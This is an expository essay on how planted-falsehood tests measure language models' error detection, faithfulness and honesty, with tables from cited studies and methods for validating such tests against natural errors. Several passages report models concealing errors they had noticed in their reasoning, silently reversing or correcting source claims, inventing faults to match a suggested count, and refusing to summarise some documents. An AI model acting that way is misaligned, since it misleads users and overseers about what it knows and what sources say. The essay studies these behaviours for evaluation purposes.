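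A sentence can be true and faithful and also show that the model detected the error, as in "The report gives an increase of 20%, but its own figures imply 25%." It would still be true without the second half, because it attributes the figure to the report. "Revenue rose by 20%", which drops the attribution, is false. Small differences in wording therefore matter when a tester decides whether a model has passed on a falsehood.

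### What a model can do with a planted falsehood

Whether a response is right also depends on what the user asked for.

| Response to "up 20%" | What it shows | Right when the user wants | Wrong when the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags it when asked to look for errors | Error detection | A proofreader | – |
| Flags it unasked | Error detection and a readiness to volunteer problems | A summary to base a decision on | An exact transcript with no comments |
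| Repeats it | Faithfulness, if the model attributes it to the report | A quotation or transcript | To know how fast the company grew |
| Changes it to 25% without saying so | Knowledge of the right figure, but not faithfulness | A corrected copy | A record of what the accountant wrote |
| Notices it and says nothing | Error detection without disclosure | An exact transcript with no comments | A list of errors |

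Most planted-falsehood tests count only the first response as a success. The third and fifth can have identical text, so a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. If the user asked for a list of errors, keeping quiet is dishonest. If the user asked for a summary, keeping quiet is at least unhelpful, and it is also dishonest if the summary presents the 20% as fact.

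### Silent correction

In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correct a source without being asked to. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones. In one version, software slightly shifted the numbers BERT uses to represent a name and chose the word closest to the result, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". In the other, GPT-4o chose a replacement of the same type and similar length.

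Eight models then summarised the texts. A program counted a silent correction if the summary contained the original name and not the replacement. The rates look low because summaries leave out most names, so the next table also gives corrections as a share of the names that appeared in either form, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Corrected, replacement by BERT | Share of names mentioned | Corrected, replacement by GPT-4o | Share of names mentioned |
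|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |

Larger models generally corrected more, probably because they remember more of Wikipedia. Among the Llama models, this trend is clear when BERT chose the replacements and weak when GPT-4o did. The small reasoning model o4-mini is an exception, since it corrected the most in both versions. BERT's replacements may have prompted more corrections because they fitted the text less well. The software reduced multi-word names to a single word, which could visibly damage the text.

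GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Most of this difference is because summaries mention early names more often. Of the names it mentioned, GPT-4o corrected 41% of the early ones and 21% of the late ones.

A silent correction shows that the model has the right name in memory, but not that it noticed a conflict. It may simply have written the more familiar name. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told the models to use only the given text, the correction rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fell by about half, so these two models could only partly suppress the behaviour.

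Experiments on transcription, where the model's only task is to copy the text faithfully, found much the same. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen model transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that explicitly telling two small models not to correct anything removed only about 30 to 50% of the extra errors they made when transcribing text with altered words.

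Zahraei and colleagues studied silent correction with claims that models reject more strongly. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each of which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim, which most models would accept in one and reject in the other. For example, one says that infants should sleep on their backs and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The measure compares how often a model summarises each kind faithfully:

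faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

The gap was 7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 26 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The largest gap was 32 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was close to zero on open questions, such as whether there are other universes, so models departed from the source mainly on questions to which they already had a firm answer.

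The models didn't all depart from the source in the same way. Claude refused to summarize documents with dangerous or prejudiced claims 47% of the time, which at least conceals nothing. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, reported the opposite of the source without any notice in 47% of cases. That figure was 6% before a training stage that rewards preferred answers.

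This behaviour may be much rarer with ordinary text. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models silently reversed the claim in 2 of 4,592 responses. They often weakened it instead, for example by writing "claims" where the post was more definite. Zahraei and colleagues count this weakening as unfaithful, but many newspaper editors would require it.

An instruction to be faithful can also make summaries less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often reported prejudiced claims accurately and added a separate note that they were doubtful, which was the only response both faithful and open about the disagreement. Instructions that ruled out any opinion or judgement of its own banned that response, and its rate of faithful summaries on those documents fell by 26 points.

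These results complicate any test that uses a summary to infer whether a model detected a planted falsehood. If "25%" appears in a summary of the altered Halden report, one tester may credit the model with resisting a falsehood and another may record a failure to report the source accurately, and both would be correct.

### Asking for errors and waiting for them

In an early experiment, how well language models found planted errors depended on what they were asked to do. Liu and Shah, in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that language models found the errors in 7 of the papers when asked specifically about errors. Xi and colleagues recount that GPT-4 did worse when asked to review the paper as a whole. Thirteen papers are too few for a precise comparison,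 and GPT-4 is now an old model.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same effect on 1,200 flawed maths problems. In one, 10% of a library's books are in German, but the figure is 20% in a later sentence. Each of 15 models received every problem twice, once as an ordinary question and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. A model succeeded if it identified and explained the flaw.

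| Model | Flagged unasked | Flagged when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

All 15 models flagged far more flaws when told to check than when unasked, but their ranking changed. o4-mini rose from last to second, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from first to eighth. The rank correlation between the two conditions is only about 0.1, so testing whether these models find flaws when told to check would have been almost useless for predicting which ones would point them out unasked.

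The instruction may also lead models to criticise sound problems, but the experiment didn't test the instruction on any, so how often this happens is unknown.

More recent models still miss many flaws when they aren't asked to look for them. *RPCBench* (2026) put flawed premises into requests for recommendations, and 11 models detected an average of 52% of them unprompted. Once a model had detected a flaw, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly, so detection was the main obstacle.

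The wording of a request can even determine how many errors a model reports, and can lead the model to make false statements of its own. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which a human annotator found four errors and GPT-4o reported one. When the prompt suggested that there were six, GPT-4o reported exactly six, reaching that number by including trivial or nonexistent faults such as the spacing around punctuation.

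### How human reviewers compare

The journal experiments with planted errors resemble the unprompted condition, because journals ask reviewers for an overall judgement of a paper. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) reports the eight-error trial, which involved 420 reviewers. About half returned a review, and these reviews mentioned two of the eight errors on average. Neither concealing the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign made a significant difference.

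*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the larger trial, which randomly assigned the 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to one of two kinds of training or to none. On each of the three test papers, the reviewers found an average of between about 2.6 and 3 major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which summarises medical research, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

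These results don't show that medical reviewers are untruthful. Reviewers are busy, they read for importance and originality as well as for mistakes, and some may have stopped listing faults once they had decided to reject the paper. Similarly, a model that misses a planted falsehood isn't necessarily untruthful. The results are also a poor benchmark for claims that models outperform people, unless the model receives the same request as the reviewers. GPT-5 scored 64% on FIND when asked directly to look for inconsistencies.

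### Ignorance, inattention and deference

A model may miss "up 20%" because it doesn't know how to calculate a percentage increase. It may know how but not check this figure. Or it may trust the accountant, or assume that the user wants it to work with the report as it stands. The first two explanations concern the model's abilities, and the last two concern how it treats other people's statements.

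To test for ignorance, the tester can ask the model for the same fact without the document, for example "What is the percentage increase from 40 to 50 million?" A model that answers 25% has the knowledge. For facts that appear only in the document, such as the revenue of the two branches, the tester can show the model only the conflicting sentences and ask whether they agree.

A tester can check for deference by keeping the text the same and changing how much authority it has. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models had to recognise when a newer internet standard had replaced an older one. They received the texts of both standards, and in some trials they also received a damaged record that was presented as authoritative but didn't show the replacement. The next table shows, for three of the models, how many of the 24 faults each one caught.

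| Model | Texts only | Texts and damaged record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude | 17 | 9 |

The models had caught the same faults from the same texts, so ignorance can't explain the drop. The obvious explanation is that they deferred to the record, although a model might also have used the record as a shortcut and read the texts less carefully. When the models missed a fault, they never remarked that the record and the texts disagreed.

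A model that appears to defer to a planted falsehood is sometimes reading the question reasonably. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented details to maths problems. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the invented detail was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42. Across four small and medium-sized models, usable details cut by 8 to 30 percentage points the share of problems that a model flagged as unanswerable. Madiraju concedes that a user who says "given that" may be entitled to stipulate the facts. Accepting an invented price is more dangerous when it comes from a faulty database.

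Inattention can result from how a company deploys a model. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted contradictions between distant sections of long contracts and specifications. In one comparison, a single copy of Claude Opus 4.7 that read the whole document found 87.5% of them. When five copies each reviewed different sections and a final step combined their reviews, the combined review found 15%. No copy in that setup was in a good position to compare the conflicting passages.

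Suppose a model misses 40 of 100 planted falsehoods. When the tester shows it the relevant figures alone, it gets 30 of the 40 right, so about 10 of the misses look like ignorance. The tester then presents those 30 again in their original documents, describing each document as a trainee's unchecked draft, and the model flags 12. Some of the 12 may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. If the model flags 5 of the 30 when the tester repeats the original request, only about 7 of the misses point to deference. The other 23 of the 30 are probably due to inattention.

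### When a model knows more than it reports

The important cases for honesty are those in which a model has recognised the error but its answer conceals it. Li, Li and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In the maths problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, or 91 yards, but another sentence says she used 182. The model went over the contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning and decided to ignore the fraction. Its final answer used the 182 yards and never mentioned the conflict.

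Fukui describes longer examples in which a model's private notes explained what was wrong with a document, but its final report approved it. It is unclear how often this happens. Fukui tried to count such reports with an automated judge, but only 17 to 50% of the reports it flagged were real cases, depending on the instructions.

Many models don't show their reasoning, and the reasoning that others show may not reflect how they reached the answer. Asking the model a separate question avoids this difficulty. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) compares what models write about a research question with what they answer when asked separately whether anyone has studied it. Current models were right 91 to 99% of the time on the separate question, yet their ordinary answers could still imply that earlier studies existed when there were none. This gap between judgement and answer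 tended to be larger in more capable models. By the practical definition of belief given earlier, an ordinary answer that contradicts the model's separate judgement misreports what the model believes, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to deceive.

A higher detection rate can also reflect a greater readiness to report problems rather than a better ability to recognise them. Fukui separated the two by including documents without planted contradictions. When several copies of a model shared the work, later Claude models missed fewer contradictions than earlier ones but also raised more false alarms on the clean documents, so they had become quicker to report a problem.

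### A narrow test for a narrow claim

People who build planted-falsehood tests can reply that they never set out to measure truthfulness. Xi and colleagues deliberately separate error identification from the rest of peer review. They imagine a reviewer who uses a model to highlight suspicious passages and then checks each one. This reviewer needs the model to find errors when asked, whether or not it would have volunteered them.

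This is a good defence of the tests, provided that the planted errors resemble those the reviewer will meet. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, GPT-5 found 50% of the errors in a set of English financial documents, and 57% of its flags were correct. An auditor could use these figures to decide whether GPT-5 is worth running on similar documents, but they don't measure whether GPT-5's own account of a company's finances can be believed.

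The defence fails when a developer cites a detection rate as evidence that a model is truthful or honest. A model can avoid an error without detecting it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Nusrat's experiment with radiation doses.

A detection rate can still contribute to a test of honesty, because it helps to rule out ignorance. If a model flags "up 20%" when asked to check the Halden report, but tells an investor in another conversation that revenue rose by 20%, the tester knows that the model could recognise the figure as wrong. To find out why the model repeated the figure, the tester can then vary the investor's request and how authoritative the report appears.

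## How to check whether a planted-falsehood test is valid

An auditor who wants to choose a model by its score on planted falsehoods can first check whether that score predicts how well a model finds natural errors, by running the same models on both kinds of error and comparing the results. It is hard to collect enough natural errors for this because careful writers and editors leave few behind. *CLFEC* (2026) reports that three proofreading products found an average of only 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters of professionally edited Chinese text. At that rate, collecting 400 errors would take about a million characters of text, and *CLFEC* used planted errors instead.

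### What each source of natural errors selects for

Testers usually rely on errors that somebody has already recorded, and these may differ from the errors that nobody noticed. Newspaper corrections are an extreme case. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, the journalism researcher Scott Maier describes tracking 1,220 stories that the newspapers' own sources had identified as factually wrong. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of them, slightly under 2%. Maier and a colleague had earlier found that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Sources thought many of the errors too minor to correct, and some expected a correction to do little good or feared reprisals. Published corrections also tend to be short. Of the 234 Nikkei corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues sorted, only 30 involved a phrase that replacing a word could not fix.

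Retracted papers contain more serious problems, but a reader often couldn't find them in the text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined the stated reasons for about 12,650 retractions. These included errors or unreliable results (27% of notices), faked peer review or a company that sells fabricated papers (22%), problems with images (17%) and plagiarism (11%).

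Official corrections to laws have the advantage of giving the exact wording before and after. But when Gracia had an AI model classify 100 corrections to European Union law, only 46 changed anything important, such as a figure or the scope of a rule. Many of these errors are also impossible to recognise from the wording. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 serious errors, and they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, when guessing would average 50%. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. A tester therefore has to record whether a reader could detect each natural error from the document alone.

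Lovering and colleagues compared successive versions of research papers by hand and acknowledge that this favours errors that authors were able to find and fix. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the comments that mathematicians attach to updated papers, such as a note that a lemma contained a miscalculation, to collect 109 errors in 100 papers. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of them with either of two methods, even after eight runs. The comments usually give an error's location without explaining what is wrong, so a model can get credit for naming the right lemma for the wrong reason.

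Peer reviewers find errors that authors missed, but authors then tend to fix them. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) therefore used only papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from a machine-learning conference and whose authors had not replied to the reviewers. From 18,009 reviews, it collected 384 inconsistencies, mostly involving figures, in 353 papers. These papers are probably weaker than published ones, and the collection includes only errors that a busy reviewer noticed.

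Wikipedia is open to anyone, but too large to search by hand. To build their collection, WikiCollide, Semnani and colleagues extracted 89,300 facts from well-maintained articles and used a language model to select 1,880 that seemed likely to conflict with something. People then judged the facts using CLAIRE, the team's search system. Of the 955 facts in the final set, 331 contradicted another part of Wikipedia. More than half of the contradictions were numerical, and in 42% of those the numbers, often years, differed by one.

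This method favours contradictions that a language model can find, which is a weakness in a test of language models. Warning tags from Wikipedia's editors are an alternative, but Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged contradictions. Even on its own collection, CLAIRE rated a contradictory fact as more suspicious than a consistent one only about 75% of the time.

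### How models have scored on natural errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, the best-known collection of errors in scientific papers. The errors come from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. The team started with tens of thousands of comments and kept those that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then excluded papers from before 2024, errors that a reader could detect only with outside material, and errors that the original authors had not acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers.

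Each of ten models received the text and images of every paper and had to list all the errors with their locations. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The measured precision is probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that matched no known error as false. They considered unknown errors very unlikely, but Lovering and colleagues judged most of GPT-5's unmatched flags on research papers to be real inconsistencies.

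o3's recall on SPOT depends heavily on the mix of errors. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but it never found a duplicated figure. SPOT contains 37 equation and proof errors and 27 duplicated figures, and it would contain many more duplicated figures if Son and colleagues had not removed some to stop them from dominating. The 21.1% recall is therefore not an estimate of the share of errors that o3 would find in scientific papers generally.

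Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) selected 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and has the same model examine each one at length, found 89.7%.

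Jayaram and colleagues set these results beside the original 21.1%, but that number includes the duplicated figures. They also used a more lenient grader and say the numbers are not directly comparable. Some of the improvement could come from memory or web search, since a model trained after 2024 may have read that a paper was withdrawn, and the tool can search Google. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. When conference authors tried an earlier version of the tool on their own papers, 56% of them at one conference and 65% at another rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

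PRISMM-Bench is easier than a detection test. In its main task, a model sees the conflicting parts of a paper and chooses from four descriptions of what is wrong. Across this and two related tasks, 21 models had average scores between 27.8% and 53.9%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 had the highest average, but its score on the main task fell from 63.8% to 46.9% when it received the whole paper instead of the relevant parts.

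A test built on natural errors can still contain artificial clues to the right answer. Selch and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the answer options, and the same model chose the right one 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper the question was about. After they converted the options into a uniform, structured format, its accuracy fell to 34.0%.

Lovering and colleagues are among the few who ran the same models on planted and natural errors in similar kinds of document. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies in FIND. It found 12 of the 25 inconsistencies (48%) that researchers had later fixed in their own papers. In 45 financial reports with inconsistencies that analysts had discovered, the best recall was 7 to 11%.

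Most of the inconsistencies in those financial reports involved sums over long tables, and a reader needed an average of 19 passages to establish one, compared with five in FIND. The scores may be low because the sums were long rather than because nobody had planted the errors.

### A measure for faults that tests detect only sometimes

A ranking of models shows which one is better, but not how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Engineers who test neural networks have developed a more informative measure. A neural network learns from examples through a partly random process, so training it twice gives two slightly different networks. A test may detect a fault in one and miss it in the other.

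In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) studied 86 real faults, 19 in the training data, such as missing entries, and 67 in the training program. They made mutants from the repaired version. They created some before training, for example by mislabelling part of the data or slowing the rate of learning. They created others after training by damaging the finished network, for example by adding noise to the numbers it had learned.

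They trained each version five times and ran it on a set of test inputs. An input detects a fault if the repaired network classifies it correctly and the faulty one does not. The detection probability is the share of the five runs in which this happens. For a mutant and the corresponding real fault, they calculated two figures, adding up over all inputs:

coupling strength = sum of the smaller of the two probabilities / sum of the mutant's probabilities

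overlap = sum of the smaller of the two probabilities / sum of the larger of the two

Coupling strength is 1 if every input detects the real fault at least as often as it detects the mutant. Overlap is 1 only if every input detects both equally often. If a few inputs detect the mutant, and those inputs and many others detect the real fault, coupling strength is high but overlap is low, because the mutant reproduces only a small part of the fault's effect.

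Mutants made before training were more realistic by both measures. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of these mutants. Most of the rules for making them had a median coupling strength above 0.5, while the best rules for damaging a finished network reached about 0.5. Overlap was low for both kinds of mutant, at about 0.15 to 0.25 for those made before training and below 0.20 for those made afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues cite estimates that mutants made before training take 60 to 150 times as long to make, because each one requires new training.

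Documents may work the same way. Changing a figure in the accountant's spreadsheet and then producing the Halden Tools report from it would resemble introducing a fault before training, while editing the finished report would resemble damaging a trained network. If the comparison holds, an error planted in the spreadsheet should behave more like a natural error than one planted in the report, but nobody seems to have tested this.

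### Applying the measure to models that look for errors

The following adaptation is original, and its figures are invented. In a document test, the models do the detecting, so they take the place of the inputs. Each model has one detection rate for planted falsehoods and another for natural errors. Suppose three models find 80%, 60% and 20% of the planted falsehoods and 30%, 20% and 10% of the natural errors. The smaller rates are all natural ones, so:

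coupling strength = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375

The planted and natural error rates rank the models in the same order, but the models found well under half as many natural errors as you would expect from their planted scores. The next table keeps the planted rates the same and adds two other sets of natural rates.

| Natural rates of the three models | Rank correlation | Coupling strength | Overlap |
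|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | −1 | 0.625 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the natural errors are easier than the planted ones. Coupling strength is at its maximum, and only the overlap shows the mismatch. In the third row, coupling strength is higher than in the first, even though the model that does best on planted falsehoods does worst on natural errors. A tester should therefore report the rank correlation along with coupling strength and overlap.

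Chance alone will keep the overlap below 1, because two samples of the same kind of error never give identical rates. To measure this effect, the tester can split the natural errors randomly into two halves and calculate the overlap between them. If that overlap is 0.9, the overlap between planted falsehoods and natural errors is unlikely to be much higher.

### Planting falsehoods that match the natural errors

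The financial reports in the study by Lovering and colleagues differed from the documents in FIND in several ways at once. A tester can avoid this by using the same documents for both kinds of error, much as Just and colleagues made their mutants from the repaired version of each faulty program:

1. Take a document with a known natural error and correct only that error. This gives a clean copy.
2. In a second clean copy, plant a falsehood of the same type, using the method that the test normally uses.
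3. In a third, make a sham edit as a control.
4. Show each model all four versions in separate conversations, with the same instructions, and repeat each run about five times.

Planting the falsehood in the same report as the original error keeps the topic and length the same for both. If the report wrongly gave revenue growth as 20%, the planted falsehood might be a wrong percentage elsewhere in the report. It should also take a similar amount of reading to detect, since a mistake that a reader can find in one sentence isn't comparable to one that requires adding up a long table.

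The difficulty has to match within each type of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with subtle, clear and blatant errors of four types and warns that these difficulty labels are not comparable across types. A subtle mistake in a citation may be easier to find than a clear one in a proof.

A model should pass only if it identifies the known error and explains it correctly. Asking only whether the document contains an error is not enough. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given, and one did so for almost every article. Such a model would appear to detect almost every natural and planted error, but it would also report errors in the clean copies.

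Flags on published papers can't replace a list of known errors either. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an automatic checker that found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible natural mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The share of natural mistakes that the checker found is unknown because people examined only what it had flagged.

Matching can also go too far if the tester discards every natural error that the planting method could not have produced, because the remaining errors will then resemble the planted ones by design. The tester should report how many natural errors had no planted counterpart and how often the models found them.

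Even if a model finds planted and natural errors of each type at the same rate, its overall scores on the two may differ, because the types can occur in different proportions. Litvak suggests weighting the results by how often each type of error occurs in a random sample of papers. Suppose a model finds 70% of wrong numbers and 30% of omissions, and 80% of the planted errors are wrong numbers and the rest are omissions. Its score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If natural errors are half wrong numbers and half omissions, the weighted score is 50%.

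### Separating error detection from general ability

As with the size of test suites, general ability may account for a high correlation between planted and natural scores. The tester can compare models with similar scores on a general test, or calculate the partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree once a third is held fixed. If *r* is the ordinary correlation and P, N and G stand for the planted, natural and general scores:

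partial correlation = (r(P,N) − r(P,G) × r(N,G)) / √((1 − r(P,G)²) × (1 − r(N,G)²))

Suppose the planted and natural scores have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with the general test. The partial correlation, controlling for the general test, is then (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.21, so almost all of the apparent agreement came from general ability.

This result is not inevitable. Son and colleagues compared o3 with Llama-4-Maverick on six tests, and the gap was widest on SPOT, at about 20 percentage points. Finding natural errors therefore seems to require something that general tests measure poorly. The validation study has to establish whether planted falsehoods measure it better.

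### How many errors and how many models

GPT-5 found 12 of 25 natural inconsistencies in research papers, or 48%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 25) = 0.48 ± 0.20

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 68%, which includes GPT-5's 64% score on planted inconsistencies. These papers alone therefore don't show that natural inconsistencies are harder to find. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would take a sample of about 380 errors. PRISMM-Bench is just large enough for that, but SPOT is far too small.

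Comparing two similar models also takes hundreds of errors. Suppose the tester has 400 natural errors. Model A finds 60 that B misses, and B finds 40 that A misses, so A leads by 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for that lead runs from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, so A may be barely better than B or far better.

Running a model five times on 25 errors gives a better estimate for each error, but the sample still contains only 25 errors. In Gracia's results, five models answered 59 questions about corrected errors. They committed to one version in 127 answers, and 45% of those gave the wrong version. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 36 to 54%, but accounting for several answers to the same question widens it to 31 to 60%.

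Two other papers take such groups into account. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an analysis that groups results by error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling whole papers, which suits documents that contain several errors. The tester draws papers at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the detection rate. After thousands of such rounds, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

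The number of models also matters for rankings and partial correlations. With 14 models, the partial correlation of 0.21 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, even if the tester has measured every detection rate perfectly. A few hundred errors and a dozen models may be enough to estimate how much less often models detect natural errors than planted ones, but not to show that planted falsehoods add anything to a general test.

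### Repeating the check for new models

The relationship between scores on planted falsehoods and performance on natural errors may hold for one generation of models but not the next. If new models find nearly all the planted falsehoods, their scores will be too similar to tell them apart, even if they differ widely on natural errors. Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem with several very easy datasets, where nearly every network was perfect and both of their measures fell to zero.

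Newer models may also have been trained on the natural errors, sometimes without the corrections. Gracia estimates that one collection of scientific text for training models includes about 12,200 retracted papers, and that it never mentions the retraction for 79% of them. A model trained on such a paper may accept the error because it was in the training data, while a model trained on the retraction notice may flag it from memory. The tester therefore needs errors from documents published after the new model's training ended.

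A good way to repeat the check is to predict the result first. In the invented example, the share of natural errors the models found was 0.375 times the share of planted ones. If a new model finds 90% of the planted falsehoods, the tester should expect it to find about 34% of the natural errors. If it finds 70% of the natural errors instead, the old ratio no longer applies.

### What each outcome would permit

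| Result of the study | What the tester could claim |
|---|---|
| Planted and natural rates are close, including for new models | The planted rate estimates the share of similar natural errors that a model finds |
| Natural rates differ from planted rates by a steady factor | Planted scores rank the models and, after correction by that factor, give a rough natural rate |
| Rankings agree overall, but not among models of similar general ability | Planted falsehoods add nothing to a general test when choosing a model |
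| Rankings disagree | The score describes only how well a model finds planted falsehoods of this kind |
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Nothing yet about natural errors |

The second result, that the model finds about a third as many natural errors as planted ones, can help an auditor plan how much checking to leave to people. This ratio applies only to the kind of document and the instructions in the study, and it may vary with the type of error.

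All these claims also depend on where the natural errors came from. In Maier's study, newspapers left roughly 98% of flawed stories uncorrected. If a tester collects natural errors from newspaper corrections, even perfect agreement would not show how well the models find errors in the uncorrected stories.
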